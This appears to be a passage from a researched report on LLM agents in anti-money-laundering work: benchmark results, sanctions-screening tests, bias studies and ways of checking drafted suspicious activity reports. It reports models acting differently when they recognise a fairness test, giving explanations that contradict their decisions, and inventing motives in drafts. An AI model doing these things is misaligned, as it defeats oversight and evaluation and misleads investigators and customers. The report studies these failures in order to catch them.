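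In ATO and Bitpoint, the agent made the opposite mistake and submitted almost every transfer it found. It submitted 333 of the 334 transfers in the ATO file, and 648 of the roughly 658 it came across in Bitpoint. These submissions captured nearly all the laundering, but only about one in a hundred of the addresses in each belonged to the labelled flow. If those addresses were bank customers, almost everyone on the investigator's list of suspects would be innocent. In BadgerDAO, precision and recall were both very low. The agent came across all 189 labelled transfers but submitted only six transfers in total. Only one of the six was labelled, and it was the clue the agent had started with.

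Fu and colleagues also ran four OpenAI models three times each on Bybit, with the same clues, tools and instructions. These are the averages:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Retention | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.64% | 1.95% | 52.24% | 4.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.46% | 2.19% | 4.58% | 2.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.00% | 1.82% | 2.37% | 3.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.41% | 0.89% | 3.67% | 1.38 |

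A bank that compared only precision would choose Luna, which submitted fewer than 100 of the 199,518 labelled transfers, against about 2,000 for Astra. These counts come from multiplying coverage by retention. Sol came across slightly more of the laundering than Astra but left out 95% of what it came across.

### Why evidence goes missing

Fu and colleagues also ran the four models on three more cases, all smaller, for a total of 36 runs. The agents retrieved every labelled transfer in 31 of those runs. Of the transfers missing from the final lists, 97.63% had already appeared in a query result, so the agents rarely failed because they had searched too little.

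Some of that evidence may be lost during the investigation. When the model's input reaches 200,000 tokens, the software compresses the history, which can remove details of earlier transfers. Fu and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent record of relevant transfers outside the conversation, but they did not test whether this would improve retention. The low figures on Bybit may also be due to the length of the final answer, which has to list several thousand transfers by identifier.

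Other omissions are defensible. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent left out 193 labelled transfers it had come across, 192 of which had an amount of zero. Zero-amount transfers may help to show that two addresses are connected, but they move no money. In the Cashio case, all 12 runs found every labelled transfer that moved money after the first known theft, and the models differed mainly over zero-amount transfers and activity before the theft.

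The Vulcan Forged omissions are harder to judge. The agent left out some payments because stolen money had mixed with other money in the same account, and it could not confirm which had been sent on. If an account receives $50,000 of stolen money and $50,000 of wages and then pays out $50,000, the records don't show whose money left. Leaving the payment out protects a recipient who may be innocent, but including it may help police find the stolen money. It is best to describe the payment in the suspicious activity report and say that its link to the theft is uncertain, so that the investigator can decide whether to pursue it.

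Several studies outside finance have looked at when agents stop searching. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on questions that required following citations between scientific papers. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 tended to stop too soon, which accounted for 34–44% of their failures on questions that needed two papers. Gemini 3 Flash and the DeepSeek models mostly kept reading after they had found what they needed. An instruction to search longer would therefore help some models and waste money on others.

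Instructions may do little to help agents decide when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), researchers told agents that they could answer without evidence, or that their number of steps was limited. These instructions changed when the agents stopped, but stopping still depended little on whether they had judged the evidence useful. Some of the models were small, and stronger ones may do better. The order of the evidence also matters. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found, in small artificial test worlds, that the evidence agents saw first swayed their final answer more when they searched for themselves than when they received everything at once. An agent that first opens the article about the other Martin Cole may interpret the bakery's deposits differently.

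A more promising approach is to take the decision to stop away from the agent. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an outside program that prevented an agent from finishing after one shallow pass. In one run, the agent searched further and gave the same answer, so the extra pressure did not lead it to invent a finding. OnePay's fixed order of steps does something similar for bank alerts. The program can require the agent to open the customer's messages and all of the customer's accounts before it writes anything.

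Banks can also change what the agent hands over. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) requires the model to list contradicting and missing evidence separately from the evidence that supports its recommendation. The model must also suggest next steps, such as looking further back in time or checking related accounts. This would work well for the missing oven invoice, but not for Cole's personal account if the agent never found out that the account existed. A query log, written by ordinary software, is more dependable here because an investigator can see from it that nobody searched for other accounts.

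### How far the AMLBench figures can be trusted

The labels in AMLBench depend on where an earlier search stopped. Most of the older cases come from a study of Ethereum thefts, *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The study's program starts at the thief's known addresses, treats most recipients as further laundering accounts, and continues layer by layer until it reaches an exchange or similar service. It also stops at a fixed depth, or when a layer contains too many addresses. An agent that correctly follows the money further may lose precision, and an innocent recipient may be labelled as a laundering account. Some of the 282 transfers marked wrong in ATO could therefore be right, although probably not most.

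The Bybit labels have better support. They come from tags published by blockchain security companies. *FlowShield* (2026), which assembled the labels, checked 800 transactions by hand and found no errors. But much of the Bybit money moved on to Bitcoin, and AMLBench covers only Ethereum. *LOCARD* (2026) describes an agent that follows money from one blockchain to another and tests it on parts of the Bybit route.

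One run per case is also weak evidence. Two Astra runs on the SpankChain case submitted the same 30 labelled transfers, but one added 18 more unlabelled transfers than the other. Its precision was about 57%, compared with about 86% for the other run.

A bank has its customers' names, occupations and messages, which Ethereum does not record, but it usually cannot follow money that goes to another bank. The percentages from AMLBench therefore do not apply to banks, though the finding that an agent can retrieve evidence and then leave it out may well apply.

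### Searching the news for a customer's name

An adverse news check has no full set of records to work through, so the search has to stop at an arbitrary point. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that stops after ten results. The agent searches Google for the customer's name, adding details such as a date of birth if the bank has them, and downloads the pages it finds. It cuts them into overlapping passages and picks out the most relevant ones. For each page, a language model then scores from 0 to 1 whether the page describes a person with that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activity is. A final step combines all the scores and written reasons into an overall risk score, also from 0 to 1.

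Chernakov and colleagues tested the agent with three models on four groups of people. These are the average scores:

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politicians and officials | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

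The first and last groups are both easy cases, so the gap between them is less impressive than it looks. The computer scientists publish a great deal, so their top ten search results are likely to be about their research. A search for a person under sanctions is likely to bring up the sanctions. An ordinary customer who shares a name with a criminal is a much harder case, and none of the groups consists of such people.

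The watchlist group is closer to what a compliance department needs to find, since it includes people whom regulators have fined, banned or warned investors about. Their average score was below 0.2. Some of them may have done little wrong, but a bank that set its threshold at 0.5 would probably clear most of them. Chernakov and colleagues do not report how many people the agent would miss or wrongly flag at any threshold, and they note that the scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% probability.

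The first question is also flawed, because it asks how confident the model is "that this document describes a person named" X, when the bank needs to know whether the document is about its customer. The 2021 article in the bakery file does describe a person named Martin Cole, so a score of 1 would be correct whether or not he owns the bakery. Sanctions name matching has the same problem. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may confuse people who share a name, or fail to connect two spellings of the same name.

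The paper also acknowledges that the agent misses any article that Google does not index or does not rank among the first results. The agent reads only English, and it gives a story from twenty years ago the same weight as one from last week. It would find nothing about a customer's conviction if only Turkish newspapers had reported it. Someone could also plant a page for the agent to find. In all these cases, "a search found no adverse news" might be literally true, but it would be more honest to add that the search covered ten results in English.

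### Judging a transaction by its neighbours

In some systems, software controls how much of the evidence the model receives. It builds a graph with accounts as points and payments as lines between them, then extracts the neighbourhood of one transaction (every account within a set number of steps) and converts it to text. Pirmorad (2025), in *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection*, gave such texts to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt included eight examples of laundering patterns, such as one account paying many others ("fan-out"), and four examples of normal activity. The model had to classify the neighbourhood as suspicious or not, explain why and name the pattern.

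Pirmorad tested GPT-4o on 2,000 synthetic transactions, half of them laundering. It classified 63.7% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Its precision was 62.7% and its recall was 67.7%. It recognised simple patterns best, with recall of about 80% for fan-out and 54% for random chains of transfers. Its explanations read like an analyst's, but *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) points out that Pirmorad did not compare them with real analysts' work. In the sample Pirmorad prints, GPT-4o reports "fan-out" because one account repeatedly paid one other account, which is not what the term means.

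Far fewer than half of all transactions are laundering. Pirmorad's figures imply that GPT-4o flagged about 40% of the innocent ones. If 120 transactions in 100,000 were laundering, it would flag about 81 of those and about 40,000 innocent ones. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) tested this prompt format on seven newer open-weight models at that realistic rate of 0.12%. Each model's precision was about what it would have achieved by flagging every transaction. Conventional machine learning on the same data reached a precision of 84.8% and a recall of 56.8%, although the researchers chose its threshold using the correct answers, which inflates its results.

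The language models did not get a fair test. The prompts never marked which transaction the models had to judge, and in 324 of 3,753 cases the software had cut that transaction out of the neighbourhood. But even when the transaction was present, the models flagged most of the innocent ones. Nitarach and colleagues separately tried stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 198 cases with different prompts. Sonnet's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.5%. Flagging every case would have scored 94.1%, because eight in nine were laundering.

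Pirmorad suggests having conventional software sort the transactions first and pass only the borderline ones to a language model. Nitarach and colleagues tried a version of this, using the true answers to help choose which transactions to pass on. The best F1 score rose from 68.1% to 87.3%, but they got the same score when they skipped the language model and labelled all of those transactions as laundering.

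## Clearing an alert or passing it on

Once the bakery's case file is complete, the bank has to clear the alert or escalate it. The better choice depends on how likely the alert is to be a true positive and how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the case is a true one, C_false the cost of escalating an innocent customer, and C_miss the cost of clearing a true case. Clearing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

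p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an unnecessary escalation costs the bank $50 in investigator time and a missed case costs it $10,000 on average. The threshold for escalation is then a probability of wrongdoing of 50 / 10,050, or about 0.5%, so the bank should escalate even a case that is 99% likely to be innocent.

Those are only the bank's costs. If an escalation also delays a payment and costs the customer $500, counting that loss would raise the threshold to about 5%. A bank has little reason to count it, which is partly why so many innocent customers go through a second investigation.

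At a threshold of 0.5%, a model that is right 98% of the time may be too inaccurate to clear alerts alone. If 98% of the alerts it clears involve innocent customers, the other 2% are misses, which is four times the threshold. Among 1,000 cleared alerts, those 20 misses would cost $200,000, while escalating the 980 innocent customers would cost $49,000.

But a model that is "right 98% of the time" can also be one that errs on 2% of true cases and 2% of innocent ones. If only one alert in 100 is a true case, that model would miss about one true case in every 5,000 alerts, which is well within the threshold. A bank therefore learns very little from a single accuracy figure. It needs the rate of each error and some idea of how common true cases are.

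### Three models and one written policy

Sanctions screening is a good place to measure both errors because every alert has a definite right answer. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Mehmet Murat Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested three open-weight models on 12,200 synthetic customers, including 1,200 people on the UK or EU sanctions lists. The names of the listed people appeared either exactly as listed or as a bank might record them, with aliases, Turkish spellings, a different word order or typing errors. Half of the listed people had a birth date that matched the list, and the other half had one that differed slightly, such as by a swapped day and month.

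The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some shared a listed person's name but had a birth date at least five years away from any on the list. Others had a listed person's birth date and a similar but different family name. The rest were a general population.

Software first searched the lists for similar spellings, which produced 5,823 alerts. Adding a second search, which compares numerical representations of names and can match across alphabets, raised the total to 7,383. Each model then received one alert at a time, with the customer's record, the full list entry and a 291-word bank policy. The policy allowed the model to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else, either a birth date that conflicted with every listed date or a different name. Small date discrepancies did not count as conflicts, nor did spelling variants or changes of word order count as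 different names.

Three simple rules handled the same alerts. One escalated everything and one escalated only exact date matches. The third, the policy rule, applied the policy's date clause exactly but could not judge names beyond their similarity in spelling. These are the results for the spelling search alone:

| Method | Listed people missed | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
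|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 135.5 |
| Exact date matches only | 49.1% | 24.4 |
| Policy rule | 1.8% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 0.6 |

All of the policy rule's misses came from a mistake in the test data. With the affected customers excluded, the rule missed nobody and the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%.

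The models saved work because they could distinguish similar names. The policy rule had to escalate everyone who had a listed person's birth date and a similar family name. Gemma could usually tell the two family names apart, so it escalated 7 innocent customers where the rule escalated 298, but it missed 17 listed people.

At the invented prices, using Gemma instead of the rule saves about $14,600 by sparing 291 innocent customers an investigation, but the 17 misses cost $170,000, so the rule is far cheaper. However, about one in ten customers in the test was on a sanctions list, a share no ordinary bank would see. If listed people were a hundred times rarer, the misses would cost $1,700 at the same miss rate. Gemma would then be the better choice unless a miss cost more than about $86,000, as a breach of sanctions might.

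The spelling search raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, and neither a model nor a human analyst can escalate an alert that was never raised. By comparison, each model went on to miss 17 to 25 people. The spelling search found only 69% of listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, and 90.5% of those with Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names. The second search raised these figures to 74% and 96%.

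### A correct reason and the wrong decision

Each model had to state whether the name was the same, a variant or different, and whether the date matched, differed slightly or conflicted. These assessments show that the three models failed in different ways. The counts below exclude the customers affected by the data mistake.

DeepSeek missed 21 people, 20 of whom had a small date discrepancy. In 18 of the 21 cases it reported a date conflict, which the policy prohibited. Gemma missed 17 people. In 11 of those cases it reported that the name was different, mostly when the name had a changed word order or a mistyped letter.

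Qwen missed 24 people, and in 17 of those cases its own assessments required it to escalate. It typically described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, then cleared the customer anyway. An analyst who read only the explanation would find a correct analysis and might well approve the wrong decision. Every model's decisions agreed with its assessments in at least 98.6% of alerts, but the exceptions caused most of Qwen's misses.

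Ordinary software can catch this error by comparing the two assessments with the decision and sending any contradiction to a person. This check would have caught 17 of Qwen's 24 misses. It would not have helped with Gemma, whose wrong decisions followed logically from wrong assessments. For those, Huyut recommends having people review a sample of the alerts that the model cleared because of the name.

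The larger proposal is to have software compare the dates and the model judge only the names. Software compares dates without error, whereas the models got the date status right in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts. The model could clear a customer on the name alone only if it was confident and the two names were not close transliterations. Huyut did not test this arrangement. It might have prevented up to 18 of DeepSeek's misses but only 6 of Gemma's, because Gemma's main weakness was judging names. The condition on close transliterations should help with that, but it would also send some innocent customers back to the investigators.

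The test used moderately sized models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger models may do better. Even so, a bank would gain little from using any language model to check whether two dates match.

### High scores can hide costly errors

Models score very well on a larger collection of real records. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists, registers of politicians and company registries. The task is to decide whether two records describe the same person, company or ship. Analysts at OpenSanctions, which merges such lists into one database, judged about two thirds of the pairs. The rest were inferred automatically from those judgements and are all true matches, which raises every method's score.

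OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 99.0%, compared with 91.3% for the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used. A 14-billion-parameter model that a bank could run itself reached 98.2%. One reason for the difference is that rules rely heavily on names. Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have identical names but different national identity numbers and fathers' names. The rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

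The errors look different when the two kinds are separated:

| Method | True matches missed | Different entities wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 0.6% | about 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | about 3% |

The rule-based matcher missed the fewest true matches. In this test, 77% of the pairs were true matches. At $50 per false alarm and $10,000 per miss, the rules would cost about $47 per pair and GPT-4o about $70, despite its higher F1 score. If only 1% of the pairs were true matches, as might be true of a bank's alerts, the same error rates would cost about $31 per pair for the rules and $3 for GPT-4o. The better method therefore depends on the share of pairs that are true matches, which F1 does not show.

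Smith and colleagues found that the models did poorly with names written in different alphabets and treated small data-entry errors, such as a date one day off, as proof of a different person. Their prompt told the models to look for conflicts, which probably made this worse. DeepSeek also treated such errors as proof of a different person in Huyut's test, even with a policy that forbade it.

### An agent that asks for help

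A model can refer some cases to a person. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, an agent that compares users of the payment service TikTok Pay with people on watchlists. After reaching a first judgement, ARIA answers questions about its own reasoning, such as what it has assumed and whether it knows the relevant rule. It then rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If the rating is not high, it sends a question to a compliance expert. It stores the expert's answer with a date and marks any older guidance that the answer contradicts as outdated.

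He and colleagues tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in chronological order, of which only 156 were true matches. Without any help, GPT-4o recognised 71% of the matches and cleared 65% of the other users. ARIA, built on the same model, improved as it asked more questions:

| Questions allowed | True matches recognised | Other users correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| 1,000 | 89.1% | 80.3% |
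| 3,121 (no limit) | 94.3% | 88.1% |

With 1,000 questions, the agent still missed 17 of the 156 matches. It also declared about 2,300 innocent users to be matches, and a match normally prevents someone from opening an account. If nobody checked those decisions, one in five innocent users would be turned away.

At $50 per human review, clearing the other 9,400 or so innocent users would save about $469,000. Using the agent would therefore be cheaper than reviewing everyone only if a miss cost less than about $27,600. Human experts took 12 minutes per case, so a review may well cost less than $50, which would lower the break-even point. He and colleagues list the human experts as 100% correct on both measures, but this probably means only that the experts' decisions were used as the correct answers.

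Much of the improvement came from asking experts. A simpler method, which asked them about the cases where the model was least certain, recognised 87.2% of the matches with 1,000 questions, only three people fewer than ARIA. Fuller answers also helped. With 100 questions, ARIA recognised 83.3% of the matches when the experts could explain their decisions and clarify rules, compared with 79.5% when they could reply only "match" or "no match".

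TikTok Pay has deployed ARIA. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably start from a higher level, but this test is one of the few on real compliance cases that report both kinds of error.

### Removing the evidence to test the explanation

Money-laundering alerts are harder to judge than name matches because they require interpreting a pattern rather than establishing an identity. The method of Torres and colleagues, which makes the model list contradicting and missing evidence, also makes it cite evidence for its recommendation to dismiss, monitor or escalate. Software gathers the relevant policy, customer details, transactions and similar earlier cases, and gives each item an identifier. The researchers' "output contract" requires every paragraph of the model's explanation to cite at least one of these identifiers and forbids citing anything else. A program then checks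 for invented identifiers and for amounts or dates that don't match the cited item. If it finds any, the model has to write a corrected version.

A model can satisfy all of this and still base its decision on something else, so Torres and colleagues change the case and run the model again. In one kind of test, they remove an important piece of evidence. Without the bakery's record for the previous 12 months, the model should stop citing the $22,000 monthly average and become less certain that the deposits were unusual. In the other kind, they make a small change to the facts that should reverse the decision. If the bakery's deposits had ranged from $500 to $3,000, structuring would no longer be a good reason to escalate.

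They tested the method mainly on SynthAML, a set of 20,000 artificial alerts that its developers modelled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Responded properly to removed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 18% | 78% | – |
| Machine learning on transaction graphs | 46% | 71% | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 39% |
| With cited evidence | 49% | 73% | 57% |
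| With cited evidence and changed-case tests | 53% | 75% | 76% |

The language model alone did worse than conventional machine learning. The evidence requirement accounted for most of the improvement over the model alone, and it raised the share of citations that pointed to a real item from 62% to 96%. The best version still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, and in about a quarter of the removal tests the explanation or decision did not change as it should have.

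The simple rules missed slightly fewer suspicious alerts but raised far more false alarms. For every 1,000 suspicious alerts, they would catch 30 more than the best version of the language model and escalate about 2,900 more innocent customers. If each false alarm cost $50, a bank would spend about $4,800 per extra case caught, which would be worthwhile if a miss cost $10,000. But this compares only one setting of each method. A bank could make the language model escalate more readily, so it would need to compare false alarms when both methods catch the same share of suspicious alerts.

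Torres and colleagues do not name the language models they used. They wrote the policy documents themselves and checked some of the changed cases against a stand-in set of rules or a small scoring model. The 76% figure is good evidence that the tests make explanations more faithful than citations do, but it does not show that three in four explanations would be faithful in a real bank.

### When another component made the decision

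In a system with several components, the explanation may come from a model that had no influence on the outcome. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a system that monitors Bitcoin transactions. One agent gathers evidence and another finds relevant regulations. A language model then gives a verdict with its reasons, and a further check tests whether the cited regulations support the verdict. Separately, a fixed rule can flag a case based on a risk score for the wallets involved.

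To find out which component was responsible, the researchers reran cases with each combination of components switched off and averaged the difference each one made. This average is the component's Shapley value. If the language model and the fixed rule would each have flagged a case alone, they share the credit equally. If only the rule would have flagged it, the rule gets all the credit.

The fixed rule received about 94% of the credit for flags. The language model flagged some transactions itself, but these were mostly lawful, and the later check cancelled most of those flags. An investigator could read a persuasive explanation that cited regulations when the real reason for the flag was that a number had exceeded a limit.

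The language model's own verdicts were not very independent either. When Chaughule and colleagues changed the risk score in its prompt but left the evidence unchanged, the verdict tended to follow the score. Hiding the score did not solve the problem, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen it. The model also cited regulations that did not apply, and a simple text-matching check accepted them.

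The Bitcoin data are mostly anonymous numerical features, which give a language model little to reason about. Stronger models decided correctly when the facts were explicit, so a bank's case file might produce better results. A bank should still run the same experiment on its own system before it presents the model's text to an examiner as the reason for a decision.

### Names and nationality

A customer's name can influence a compliance decision without appearing in the stated reasons. The clearest measurement comes from mortgage lending. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, inserted a deposit into a bank statement with the description "ACH CREDIT" and a name. ACH is the ordinary US system for transfers between banks. They then asked seven models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin, using ten common personal names per language:

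| Sender's name | Deposits classified as foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the original script | 92.4% |

American bank records normally use Latin letters, so the second and third rows are the most relevant. They suggest that the name alone roughly triples the chance that a model treats a deposit as foreign. The question encourages guessing, because it asks what "could" be foreign, but the sender's name is still poor evidence of where the money came from, since millions of Americans have Spanish or Chinese names.

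Some models were much worse than others. GPT-5.5 never classified a deposit from an English, Spanish or French personal name as foreign, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of cases for English names and at least 90% for Spanish and French ones. Toles and colleagues then had the models rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 and kept only the answers rated 5. This cut the average gap between English and other names from 58 to 33 percentage points. GPT-5.5's gap disappeared, but only because it no longer classified any of these deposits as foreign.

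They also tested payment services, using questions unrelated to foreign transactions. Replacing an American service such as Venmo with a foreign one changed little. Replacing the foreign service with an informal system such as hawala, which many migrant workers use to send money home, made Gemini 3.1 Pro 23 percentage points more likely to include the transaction in its answer and Claude 7 points less likely.

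These are errors of perception and would not necessarily change a final decision, but in a money-laundering case they plausibly could. The bakery's profile lists no expected foreign payments, so an agent that mistook a domestic deposit from a Mr Hernández for a foreign one would have a false reason to be suspicious.

Tests of actual decisions in other fields found much smaller effects. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. The applications were identical except for names chosen to suggest race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for applicants with Black-sounding and white-sounding names differed by 0.2 percentage points, on a base rate of 56%. The order of the candidates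 affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic difference did.

The models may have behaved more fairly because they recognised the test. When asked openly what a request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness 89% of the time if it contained several applications that differed only in the name. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also varied the quality of the applications to disguise the test. They still found no significant effect, although for loans and patients the disguised ranking test could have missed a fairly small one.

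*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) reports similar results from 7,909 decisions by four models in the same three fields. It found a small effect in hiring, where white men's names received the lowest scores. These results do not rule out a larger effect in compliance work, because compliance guidance tells banks to treat some foreign connections as risks, while a foreign name should have no bearing on a loan.

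That makes nationality harder to test than race. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a customer's country can affect a prediction. The effect is indirect when the system reacts to behaviour that may be more common among customers in that country, such as moving money often. An international student, for example, can resemble a launderer merely by having a new account and receiving money from abroad. A bank can often defend an indirect effect. The effect is direct when the system reacts to the country itself even though the behaviour is the same, which is much harder to justify.

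Multerer and colleagues measured both effects in conventional machine-learning systems, using about five million synthetic transactions. They inferred the countries from bank names and currencies, so the results do not describe any real nationality. The systems that gained the most accuracy from the country and behaviour data tended to be more unfair. A bank could test a language model by separating the two effects in the same way.

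No published study appears to have changed only the customer's name in a money-laundering case file and counted how often a language model switched between clearing and escalating. A bank could run this simple experiment by giving Martin Cole six different names, keeping every other record the same, and running each version through the model many times.

Any comparison of the results would need care, because a model's scores vary even between identical runs. Morla and colleagues initially compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the gap between two identical runs. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two random scores, even if the names make no difference.

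## False statements in the draft and how to check for them

Even if the bank is right to report the bakery, the report can contain false statements about Martin Cole. The drafting agent turns a handful of records into continuous prose, and it may fill the gap between two records with something that sounds likely but that the records don't support. Cole will normally never see the report, so the bank has to find the errors before filing it.

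### Seven errors in the bakery report

*From Tokens to Semantics*, a paper by researchers at the American bank BNY (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), sorts false statements in financial summaries into ten categories: facts attached to the wrong person or company, wrong numbers, reversed negations, confused dates, invented causes, unsupported inferences, invented details, merged claims, missing qualifiers and over-generalisations. In a suspicious activity report, it makes sense to treat invented motives and legal conclusions as separate kinds of error, because either can amount to accusing someone of a crime.

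| Error | Faulty sentence | Correction | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or date | "The largest deposit was $10,800." | "The largest deposit was $9,800." | Suggests that the bank failed to file the separate report that cash above $10,000 requires. |
| Swapped person | "Mr Cole has a 2021 fraud conviction." | Leave it out unless someone shows that the article is about him. | Attaches another man's criminal record to Cole in a database that police search by name. |
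| Invented event | "On 10 March a teller told Mr Cole about the $10,000 threshold." | Delete. | Supplies false evidence that Cole knew the rule. |
| Invented motive | "Mr Cole kept the deposits small to avoid a report." | "Each deposit was below the $10,000 reporting threshold." | States as fact the intent that makes structuring a crime. |
| Dropped qualifier | "The wire paid for two ovens." | "Mr Cole told the bank that the wire paid for two ovens. The bank holds no invoice." | Makes an unverified explanation look confirmed, so an investigator may wrongly drop the case. |
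| Inference written as fact | "The bakery sent the deposited cash to Norvant." | "The day after the last deposit, the bakery wired $128,000 to Norvant." | Ties Norvant to the suspected crime, although the bakery may have paid with other money in the account. |
| Legal conclusion | "Mr Cole laundered $131,600." | "The bank cannot establish where the $131,600 came from." | Accuses Cole of a crime when nothing in the file shows that the money is criminal. |

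The invented teller and the invented motive are especially dangerous for Cole because structuring is a crime only when the purpose is to avoid a report. A baker can legally deposit $9,500 on many days if that is what the bakery takes in, but splitting $19,000 into two deposits to avoid a report is a crime. The false $10,800 figure would mainly harm the bank. Cole would have little chance of compensation for any of these errors because the law protects banks from liability when they file reports.

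Pawar and colleagues also describe the kinds of text that provoke each error, which they had a language model write for their tests. Similar names close together lead to swaps. Many figures that differ only slightly lead to wrong numbers. Two events described side by side, with no stated connection, can lead a model to write that one caused the other, and an unnamed party can lead it to supply a name. An ordinary case file has most of these features. The bakery's file, for example, has two people named Martin Cole, 14 similar deposits and no invoice.

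The remaining categories of error are easy to find in such a file too. A model might drop the "no" from "the bank holds no invoice". It might merge two facts and write that the bakery wired $131,600, when that was the total of the deposits. Or it might write that the bakery "regularly" deposits just under $10,000, when the deposits cover only three weeks.

### Checking one statement at a time

A reader who checks a whole paragraph at once can easily overlook one false clause among several true ones. A claim-level check avoids this by splitting the draft into single statements and testing each against the case file:

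1. Split the draft into statements that can each be true or false.
2. Label each statement. A record repeats something in the file, a calculation derives a figure from the file, an inference goes beyond the file, and a judgement gives an opinion or applies a legal term.
3. Retrieve the source of each statement, such as a ledger entry, a message or an article.
4. Recompute every figure in code from the original entries, not from the system's own summaries.
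5. Compare the statement with its source and decide whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
6. Repair wrong records and calculations, qualify inferences, and delete statements without a source. Rewrite a legal conclusion as the bank's reason for suspicion.

Here are two sentences that a drafting agent might write about the bakery:

> The bakery made 14 cash deposits averaging $9,700, totaling about six times its usual monthly cash. Mr Cole, who has a fraud conviction, split the cash to avoid a report and laundered it through Norvant Trading.

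The check splits them into seven statements:

| Statement | Label | Test against the file | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery made 14 cash deposits. | Record | The ledger has 14 entries. | Keep |
| They averaged $9,700. | Calculation | $131,600 / 14 = $9,400 | Repair |
| They came to about six times the usual monthly cash. | Calculation | $131,600 / $22,000 = 5.98 | Keep |
| Mr Cole has a fraud conviction. | Record | The article gives no date of birth and mentions no bakery. | Delete |
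| He split the cash to avoid a report. | Inference | Every deposit was below $10,000, but no record shows his purpose. | Qualify |
| He laundered the cash. | Judgement | No record shows that the cash came from crime. | Rewrite |
| Money went to Norvant Trading. | Record | The bakery wired Norvant $128,000 on 24 March. | Keep and add the amount |

The revised passage might read:

> The bakery made 14 cash deposits averaging $9,400 and totaling about six times its usual monthly cash. The pattern is consistent with structuring. The bakery then wired $128,000 to Norvant Trading. The bank cannot establish where the cash came from.

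Every statement in it is now defensible. But it still leaves out Cole's explanation, because the check examines only what the draft already contains.

Splitting the draft into separate statements can introduce errors. For example, the draft may correctly say "Mr Cole told the bank that the cash came from catering jobs". If the software shortens this to "the cash came from catering jobs", the check will look for evidence of where the cash came from instead of evidence of what Cole said, and may delete his explanation as unsupported. Each statement therefore has to keep its speaker, its date and any qualifying words such as "about" or "may".

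Retrieval also needs strict rules, because a model can cite a source that does not contain the fact. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes a system that makes the model quote the passage behind each figure. Ordinary software then looks for the quotation in the document and checks that the model's name for the figure shares enough words with the source text, so that the model cannot attach a real number to an invented quantity. In a test on 899 passages from financial documents, the system rejected 754 of the 2,541 facts the model proposed, although some of the rejected facts may have been correct.

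### Fewer unsupported statements, but no more correct answers

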